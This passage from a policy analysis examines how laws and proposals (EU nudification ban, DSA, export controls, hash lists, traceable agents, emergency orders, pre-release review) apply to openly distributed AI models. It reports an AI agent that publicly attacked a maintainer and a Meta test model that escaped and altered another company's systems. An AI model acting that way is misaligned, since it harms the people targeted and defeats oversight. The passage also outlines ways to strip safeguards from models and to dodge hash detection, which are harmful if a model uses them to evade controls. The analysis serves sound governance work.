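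The ban mostly doesn't cover private users. It prohibits a "deployer" from using any system, whatever its normal purpose, to make such material, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The ban therefore probably covers a man who sells AI-generated nude pictures of strangers, but probably not a teenager who makes one of a classmate on a home computer.

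Criminal law may still apply to the teenager. Making child sexual abuse material is a crime throughout the EU, and a 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and publicly sharing sexual deepfakes of anyone. It does not require them to punish someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and never shares it. Some countries may go further, but police would rarely learn of a picture that stayed on one computer.

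### Hugging Face and the Digital Services Act

A repository is not an obvious target of the ban either, because the uploader usually decides to offer the system and the repository stores it. Hugging Face's position is less clear for Spaces, which run on its site and are open to anyone. But outside developers write most Spaces, and Hugging Face would argue that it only hosts them.

On 30 July, the Commission said it was examining AI Forensics' findings about sexual image tools on Hugging Face (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). It pointed to the Digital Services Act and to the parts of the AI Act that would take effect on 2 August. The nudification ban was still four months away. Examining a report is a much smaller step than opening a formal case, and it does not mean that Hugging Face broke the law.

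The Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, suits a repository better because it covers hosts of other people's material. A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. It must also give people a way to report such content. The Act forbids governments from making a host monitor everything it stores, so nobody could use it to make Hugging Face inspect every model on its site.

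The new ban strengthens those reports. When Transformer's reporters sent Hugging Face links to deepfake models in 2025, the company could treat them mainly as a matter of its own policy. Someone who now reports a Space built to undress people in images can cite an EU prohibition, which makes the report riskier to ignore. Reporting still depends on someone finding the tool.

The law's strictest duties, such as assessing and reducing risks across a whole service, apply only to the largest platforms. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used these duties to demand information about nudification apps from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. Its announcement does not list Hugging Face as a recipient. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people find these apps, so it makes sense to start there, but the requests do not address people who download a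 model and run it themselves.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, just after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

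The order covered DeepSeek's own service but not the downloadable weights of DeepSeek-R1. Anyone in Italy could still get the weights from Hugging Face, under a licence that allows almost any use, or access the model through another company.

Switching from the hosted service to a local copy did not undermine the order. The Garante was worried about Italians' personal data going to a Chinese company, and a copy running on a computer in Milan sends DeepSeek nothing. If the worry had been about what the model could do, such as help with hacking, the same switch would have defeated the order.

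### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 regulates published images rather than the models. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate pictures of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline.

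The Act works equally well whether the picture came from Grok, an app or a private copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the victim does not need to know which tool made it. The UK also has a 48-hour rule, whereas Shultz and colleagues note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal. But the duty to remove a picture begins only after someone has published it and the victim has found it. The maker can also produce a slightly different version, which is not an "identical copy".

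Search engines can still list a site's pages after the site has been taken down. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages on sites that were no longer online, in some cases because authorities had seized the domain. They recommend that search engines automatically remove all results from seized sites.

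### US export controls and published weights

US export rules generally exclude technology and software that are already public. If anyone can obtain a file and pass it on without restriction, the file is "published" and sending it abroad needs no licence. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

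An order like the one against Fable 5 would therefore have little effect on an American open-weight model after its release. It might stop a planned release, though the developer could argue that publishing weights is free speech. For a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3, the Commerce Department would have no American exporter to give the order to.

Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints". A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that many users depend on and few companies control. The makers of advanced chips and the cloud companies that rent those chips out are obvious candidates. A country that cannot buy enough chips will find it harder to train the next model, and a group that cannot rent them will struggle to run a large one.

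However, controls at these points are a poor response to a particular incident. Limits on chip sales take months or years to have an effect, and they restrict hospitals as well as hackers. A cloud company can act within hours, but only against an identified customer.

### Jurisdiction

Local law has the most effect on people and companies that authorities can identify and that have something to lose in the country. They include developers with local customers, large hosts, payment companies and anyone who sells or publishes illegal images under a traceable name. Many nudification sites are small and operate from abroad, so a European ban may have little effect on them.

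The first evidence is discouraging. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban took effect. The ten most popular had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). The only one that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law. One site is too few to prove that a legal base in Europe made the difference, but the result is consistent with the objection.

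The AI Act's fines may not deter small sites. For small companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

A foreign site still needs other companies to provide its domain name, hosting and payment processing and to help customers find it, and some of those companies are in Europe or do business there. Under older EU product safety rules, authorities can also have internet companies block a site that poses a serious risk, but only as a last resort. Shultz and colleagues want to go further by making app stores, hosts, payment companies and domain registrars check whom they serve.

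Civitai's ban on models of real people showed how well pressure on payments can work against a business. The same pressure would do much less to stop volunteers from copying a free file between repositories, since nobody is paying for it.

### Delay

Law can also be too slow. On the ban's first day, Austria had not named an authority to enforce it, according to a press release from the country's Green party, Grüne (2026). This matters because national authorities handle every case that the AI Office does not, probably including most small nudification sites. The office mainly handles tools that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and tools inside the very largest platforms. If a national authority asks the office to act on a system that only the office may supervise, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

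Formal cases take even longer. Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer staff than the Commission's platform team, and few outside experts could evaluate an advanced model.

Some of the delay is needed for a fair procedure. A provider gets 21 days to answer the Commission's findings, whereas Civitai's users got no time to answer its payment companies. The Commission can use interim measures when a danger is urgent, and the Garante issued its order against DeepSeek two days after first questioning the company. Under the nudification ban, individuals can also go directly to court.

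It is too early to judge the ban by what was online on its first day. The ban applied less than a year after the Grok scandal, which is fast for legislation. The EU's governments agreed their position in March 2026, negotiators reached a deal with the European Parliament on 7 May, and the ban applied from 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

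### Overreach

Rules aimed at abusers can also discourage people who publish useful models. In April, while lawmakers were still negotiating the ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, warned that the ban could go too far with open-source AI. It argued that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system.

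The final text addresses much of this objection, since it requires only reasonable safeguards and takes open release into account. But a two-person team may not know what counts as "adequate" or be able to afford a lawyer to find out, so it might not publish a harmless image model. Clear guidelines with examples of sufficient safeguards would help, and the Commission still has time to add them.

The risk of overreach is greater with Article 93 than with the nudification ban, which covers one kind of use that most people who use image generators never need. Withdrawing a general-purpose model affects new users of every kind, so the Commission has good reason to ask for narrower measures first, such as a corrected version.

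The EU ban is also narrower than the one that payment companies forced on Civitai. Someone can still publish a model for mocking a politician, as long as it has reasonable safeguards against sexual images of that person.

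## Proposals for faster intervention

Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 earlier would have made it harder for more people to get a copy, although nobody could have recalled the copies already downloaded. Six proposals would shorten such delays. Governments already review some models before release and help likely targets defend themselves. Researchers are testing a common channel for reporting flaws. Shared lists of prohibited model files, traceable agents and a dedicated emergency authority have mostly not been put into practice.

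### Common reporting channels

Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models usually has to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and many AI researchers did not know which channels existed. The paper also found little evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws their models might share.

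FLARE-AI is a single form that can send one report to many recipients. Following a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, it accepts reports of any kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has caused harm. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next, and only six fields are compulsory. The software then writes the report in a format that other organisations' systems can read and suggests recipients, which the reporter can choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. Each recipient still has to check the report and decide what to do.

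The system is still a demonstration. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face contributed to the design, and several of the organisations involved have promised to connect their own systems. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to faster repairs.

A common channel might have saved about a year in the Stable Diffusion case. Someone reported a suspicious entry in LAION's list in August 2022, but Thiel did not start work until around September 2023. FLARE-AI would have directed the person to the proper authorities, who could have checked the picture legally. It would not have forwarded the report itself, because even holding evidence of child abuse images can be a crime. Nor would it have shortened the eight months after Thiel's study came out, when the hosts knew about the problem but kept the model.

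It could also have helped in the MJ Rathbun case, where nobody outside knew which company's model had written the attack on Shambaugh. A single report quoting the post could have gone to every major supplier, and each could have searched its records for the text.

Reporting a flaw widely is riskier for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because existing copies of the model will keep the flaw. Each extra recipient increases the risk that a working attack will leak. Longpre and colleagues reply that the reporter chooses the recipients and that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. This protects the central system, but the recipients' copies of the report could still leak. A careful reporter might send the full details to the publisher and a security agency, and only a short warning to everyone else.

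FLARE-AI also does not yet track flaws that pass from a model to its derivatives. Longpre and colleagues leave this for later work. The gap is serious for open weights, since many people use derivatives and may not know which model theirs came from.

### Shared lists of prohibited files

Child-protection organisations already share hashes of known abuse images, and LAION used such lists to clean its dataset. Repositories could share hashes of prohibited models in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* comes close to proposing this. It calls for better ways to trace models and describes getting distribution platforms to adopt them as the likely main difficulty.

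A repository that removed a model would add its hash to a shared list, along with the reason and the name of the original model. Other repositories would check their existing files and new uploads against the hash. If a file matched, a staff member would decide whether it broke that site's rules or local law, and the uploader could appeal.

Sharing hashes of banned models between platforms would have helped most after Civitai's ban, when users copied thousands of the deleted models to Hugging Face. If Civitai had sent the hashes to Hugging Face on the day of the ban, Hugging Face could have blocked those copies as users uploaded them. Instead, Hugging Face heard about them from reporters in July.

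People would soon learn to get around exact hash matching. Many model files begin with a short text header, and adding one word to it gives the file a new hash without changing any of the weights. Repositories could prevent this by hashing each block of weights separately, but rounding the weights would still produce new hashes.

A more tolerant method is to treat each model's weights as a list of numbers and measure how closely two lists agree. The score would be 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Rounding the weights would hardly change the score, but neither would light retraining. A version of GLM-5.3 adapted for doctors could score almost as high as one with its safeguards removed, so the method would find all the derivatives without showing which ones were prohibited.

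To tell them apart, a repository could subtract the original GLM-5.3's weights from each version and compare only the changes. Two copies of the same altered model would have nearly the same changes, and the doctors' version would have different ones. Someone determined to avoid detection could disguise the model by training it a little more. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that people can evade tracing methods with some effort, but considers the methods useful, as fingerprints are to the police.

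One mistaken entry in a shared list could remove a lawful model from every major site, and a government could press for entries against models that mock its leaders. Repositories could reduce these risks by reviewing each match before removing a model, and by limiting the list at first to models that are illegal almost everywhere, such as those made to produce child abuse images. These steps would only partly solve the problem, because a small site with no reviewers would probably delete whatever was on the list.

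The hashes would also have to stay private. After Civitai's ban, people used a website that turned a deleted model's hash into a link to a surviving copy, so a public list would have worked as a catalogue of deleted models. The repositories could publish the number of entries and the reasons for them, and let independent auditors inspect the rest.

### Traceable agents

A week after MJ Rathbun's attack, Shambaugh called for "policy around AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability", and for platforms to be obliged to enforce it. He pointed out that the major AI companies' safety filters don't cover open models running on people's own computers. Platforms can act against an agent regardless of which model it uses.

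Labelling agents as AI would not be enough. The EU's AI Act already generally requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. MJ Rathbun was labelled as an AI on its website, and Shambaugh still could not find the person running it.

Researchers have suggested giving each running agent its own identifier, like a car's number plate, linked to a record of who is responsible for the agent. The model's name would not identify a particular agent, because thousands of agents may use the same model. The proposal is still largely unimplemented, and no such system covers the main platforms.

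An operator could prove their identity to an independent service, which would issue a digital key for the agent. The agent would sign in to GitHub with the key, so GitHub could confirm that a real person operates it without learning the person's name. If the agent attacked someone, GitHub would suspend the account and the service would pass the complaint to the operator. A court could order the service to reveal the operator's name. Shambaugh improvised part of this system when he asked the operator in his case to prove control of the agent by posting a unique key.

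For a victim with a legal claim, one court order could replace the chain of orders to GitHub, Google and others that Shambaugh described. The agent might not have stopped any sooner, because the operator already knew that people were reacting badly and left it running for six days. But the operator might have behaved differently if they had known that a court could easily find them. GitHub would also have had a clear rule for suspending the account. Platforms could use the same system to send urgent security warnings to OpenClaw owners who never read the project's advisories.

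The case for anonymity is strong, though. An operator who wants to hide will claim that their agent is a person. To catch them, a platform might have to make all its users prove that they are human, including whistleblowers, dissidents and people hiding from a violent partner. Someone could also steal the register of names, or a government could demand it.

Platforms could avoid much of this by asking for a key only when an account declares itself automated or clearly behaves that way. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity would be a far better reason to ask than an odd writing style. This rule would miss agents that post slowly, and a criminal could pay someone else to register. Traceability would therefore work mainly on careless operators, who may be responsible for a large share of such incidents. Platforms would not need to name anyone publicly. Shambaugh invited MJ Rathbun's operator to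 come forward anonymously.

### A short emergency order

When US officials wanted Fable 5 offline, they first tried persuasion and then used export rules not designed for this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict AI models. The think tank wants disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

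The European Commission can already order interim measures, but only with evidence of a breach of the AI Act. No authority has a power designed for incidents involving downloaded models, where the useful targets for an order are model repositories and companies that rent out computers. One workable proposal would create such a power, with limits on its use.

The authority could act only if a particular model or agent was causing deaths, serious injuries or the failure of an essential service such as a hospital network, or was likely to do so within days. It could not act on general worry about a model's abilities, or on damage to one person's reputation, which ordinary law and platforms' rules should deal with.

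A technical body separate from the authority would first have to reproduce the danger and show that the model gave attackers significantly more help than they could get elsewhere. The authority would need to set out reasonable grounds in writing for an initial order. To extend the order, it would have to persuade a judge that the danger was more likely than not to be real.

The first order would last 72 hours. A judge could extend it once, for up to 14 days, after which it would lapse unless the government had started an ordinary legal case. Repositories would block downloads of the named files but keep copies so they could restore access later. Cloud companies would suspend the named accounts and preserve their records. Hospitals and security teams could apply for an exemption.

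The authority would publish the order, its legal basis and its reasons within 24 hours, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. The publisher, the hosts and any affected user could appeal, and a judge would have to hear the appeal within two days. If the order turned out to be unjustified, the government would pay for the resulting losses.

Under these rules, the dispute over Fable 5 would probably have gone differently. The technical body would have asked whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic later found that its much weaker Haiku 4.5 could do the same things, so officials might never have ordered a shutdown. If they had ordered one on Friday 12 June, they would have had to justify it to a judge by Monday, whereas the actual controls lasted until 30 June.

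For a downloadable model, a single order would mainly save time by reaching several companies at once. Nine providers were selling access to GLM-5.2 the day after its weights were released, and one order could have gone to all of them. It would not have reached copies on private machines. The order would also have to name particular accounts or public services, because a cloud company usually cannot see which model a customer runs and should not have to search every customer's machines to find out.

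The Center for American Progress worries that under the current system, a president could secretly favour one company or give one political party early access to a new model. An emergency power could be abused in similar ways. But officials have already restricted two models through a private letter, with fewer limits than those proposed. A new law would improve on this only if officials could not avoid its limits by going back to export controls, so the Center for American Progress wants the same protections to apply whatever legal authority a government uses.

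An American version might also have to satisfy the First Amendment's free speech protections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include these protections either way. In 1965 the US Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to act quickly, go promptly to a judge and carry the burden of proof. The time limits and court hearings proposed here follow the same idea.

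### Review before release

Reviewers who find a danger before publication can still keep the weights from spreading. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary system for such reviews in the United States. The order calls for officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

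Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October. It is unclear how voluntary the reviews are. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners on 26 June at the government's request, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July.

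Open-weight models are largely outside this system. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models, and that the framework does not restrict open models after release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that Meta tested a closed version of its Muse Spark model and then planned to publish the weights of a newer version. During testing, the closed version had reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no reason to test the newer version less rigorously just because its weights will be public. If anything, the case for testing it before release is stronger, since Meta could not correct every copy later.

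Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose a tiered scheme that would cover open models and a wider range of dangers, including biological weapons. Government AI safety institutes would set thresholds and testing methods with help from specialists, and a developer would have to show that its model was safe enough for the kind of release it wanted. Most models could remain fully open. Above a threshold, a developer could restrict downloads of the weights to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other people could use the model in a closed test environment without downloading the weights. Some models might be too dangerous to release.

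The scheme is still only a proposal, although some developers have done parts of it voluntarily. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss for release. OpenAI trained a version of the model to do harmful tasks, and released gpt-oss after concluding that this version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. A common standard would have let outsiders compare the three companies' models.

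Work by technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute can help reviewers decide what to look for. The staff rated safeguards for open-weight models on how effective they are, how hard they are to defeat and how much more research they need. They considered it especially important to filter dangerous material out of the training data and to give auditors full access to the model. With full access, auditors can retrain the model to be as harmful as possible and measure the worst case. Testing only its normal answers would miss what happens once someone removes the safeguards. The US order does not specify whether the government gets this access.

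In one of the institute's joint studies, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added after training, with little loss of performance. Filtering may work less well for hacking, as the modest effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests. Training a model to resist tampering was much less effective, and someone could undo it in minutes with a few dozen examples. The institute notes that users can easily switch off separate filters released with a model, but says they still help prevent accidents and stop unskilled users.

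Z.ai spent two weeks on GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing the weights, and Anthropic published its own tests of the model about a month later. Under the tiered scheme, an institute would have run tests like Anthropic's before release, and Z.ai might have limited downloads to approved security researchers.

But Z.ai would have had to agree. A source told Axios that the US framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and that "China doesn't care about that". MacCarthy would instead make passing a review a condition of selling in the United States. That would influence companies with American customers, but a company that gives its model away may have little to lose. If reviewers can reject a model, governments also need a way to enforce a ban on it.

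### Would a ban on open weights work?

The debate over banning open-weight models intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Lawfare cited an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said leading AI companies or their allies were lobbying for a ban. Officials had considered placing Chinese developers on a trade blacklist and requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

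Much of the industry opposed restrictions in an open letter organised by Nvidia. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence drew attention, and Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", as SiliconANGLE reported. In the headline, Masnick accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

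The practical argument against a ban is that it would come too late. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop honest companies and researchers while criminals abroad carried on. The Stable Diffusion case supports this, since exact copies were still online two years after Runway withdrew the model. A ban based on a fixed level of capability would also quickly become outdated. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that open-weight models already exceed the capabilities that US regulators tried to restrict in the rule they abandoned in May 2025.

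A ban would also harm defenders and other legitimate users. Microsoft (2026) concedes in a letter that altered versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. A ban on the strongest open models might have denied Hugging Face's investigators GLM-5.2, which they turned to in July when hosted models blocked their requests. Researchers, hospitals and small companies would lose some of the independence they chose open weights for.

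MacCarthy also calls a general ban "a terrible idea", but would outlaw individual models that fail a safety assessment. People usually get such models from Hugging Face or run them on a large company's servers, and American law can reach both. Banning a dangerous model could therefore push it onto obscure sites that ordinary users never visit. The ban would work better with other countries' help, and MacCarthy thinks the US and China could agree on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, as they already cooperate against child abuse networks.

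This argument is persuasive about casual users, because Civitai's ban made models of real people harder to find and a legal ban would put pressure on more sites. It is less persuasive about skilled attackers, who can use a foreign site or a copy on their own hardware. MacCarthy also points out that people can remove safety features from closed models too, for instance by training them further, but the provider can still close the account or withdraw the model.

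A ban on all open weights would give up most of their benefits and only inconvenience people who have other ways to get them. A ban on one dangerous model is easier to justify, particularly if reviewers identify it before publication and it is too large to run without a data centre. Offering better models may also help. Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the UK institute suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version so that the old one becomes outdated sooner. Stable Diffusion's users showed that people will switch only if the replacement does what they want.

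### Protecting likely targets

Repairing vulnerable systems is the only one of the six proposals that works without finding the harmful copy or the person using it. A hospital that has repaired a flaw is safe from every attack that depends on it, whichever model wrote the attack. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, and suggests using that time to prepare for dangers that open models will bring later.

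Parts of this proposal already exist. The June executive order directed the US Treasury to work with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep teams from searching for the same flaws, confirm the flaws they find, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence.

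A clearinghouse could have helped OpenClaw's maintainers in February, when security advisories arrived faster than they could merge patches. It could have confirmed the reports and put the most dangerous flaws first, which would probably have shortened the wait for some fixes. But it could not have installed the fixes on owners' machines, where much of the delay occurred.

Özcan and colleagues also propose protections beyond repairs. They want national agencies to set up AI incident teams, track misuse and run drills for attacks on infrastructure. To guard against biological weapons, they want companies that make DNA to order to screen requests more carefully, so that someone who got dangerous instructions from an open model would still struggle to get the materials.

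The same teams could run a help desk for individual victims. An adviser would save a copy of the attack, find the sites and search engines carrying it, report it to them and watch for new copies. The US Take It Down Act already requires platforms to act on reports of intimate pictures within 48 hours, but victims of other attacks have no comparable right. Shambaugh was able to spend hours drafting a reply on the day MJ Rathbun attacked him, but most people would need help to do the same.

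Defensive measures put much of the work on people who did nothing wrong. A small hospital has to spend money on defences because a company elsewhere published a model, and an attacker needs to find only one unpatched machine. Governments could shift some of the cost by funding the work themselves or charging large publishers. Even if they don't, defence has to be part of any response, because some copies of a model will remain out of reach of every other measure. Defence also protects against the misuse of hosted models and stolen weights.

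A list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. The NSA's involvement may also worry software companies, because the agency both helps repair flaws and uses them to gather intelligence. The clearinghouse would be safer if it deleted the details of each flaw once a repair was ready and was required to report every confirmed flaw to the software's maintainers.

### The proposals applied to the cases

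The table applies each proposal to five cases of openly distributed AI. It excludes Fable 5 and Grok because each had a single company that could already change it for everyone. The verdicts assume that the proposal was in place before the incident.

| Proposal and status | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Civitai's models of real people | Altered versions of GLM-5.3 | MJ Rathbun | OpenClaw's January flaw |
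|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common reporting channels (being tried) | Would help in part: an earlier warning, but informed hosts kept the model | Would help in part: one report could reach several repositories | Would help in part: hosts would learn of a dangerous version together | Would help in part: every model supplier could search its records | Would not help: the maintainers already knew and had a fix |
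| Shared file lists (in use for images, on paper for models) | Would help in part: finds exact copies but misses converted ones | Would help: Hugging Face could have blocked unaltered copies on arrival | Would help in part: blocks known files, but people can cheaply make new ones | Would not help: the attack did not depend on a prohibited file | Would not help: the outdated software was lawful |
| Traceable agents (labelling partly in law, tracing on paper) | Would not help: no agent was involved | Would not help: people uploaded the models | Would not help: attackers would avoid registering | Would help in part: a court could find the operator, unless they had lied | Would help in part: platforms could pass warnings to registered owners |
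| Emergency orders (related powers in law, this version on paper) | Would not help: the harm was serious but did not fit the trigger | Would not help: other laws suit this harm better | Would help in part: reaches repositories and cloud companies but not private machines | Would not help: harm to one reputation is below the trigger | Would help in part: during an attack, cloud companies could block exposed copies |
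| Review before release (voluntary for closed models in the US, tiered scheme on paper) | Would help: reviewers could have checked the training data before anyone had a copy | Would not help: users made the adapters after the generators came out | Would help in part: only if Z.ai took part | Would not help: any capable model can write an angry post | Would not help: a hobby project would probably have escaped review |
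| Protecting likely targets (partly in law and practice) | Would help in part: victims can have pictures removed, but the model remains | Would help in part: the same limit applies | Would help in part: a repair stops attacks from every copy, but only on known flaws | Would help in part: a less prepared victim would get advice the same day | Would help in part: faster repairs, which owners must still install |
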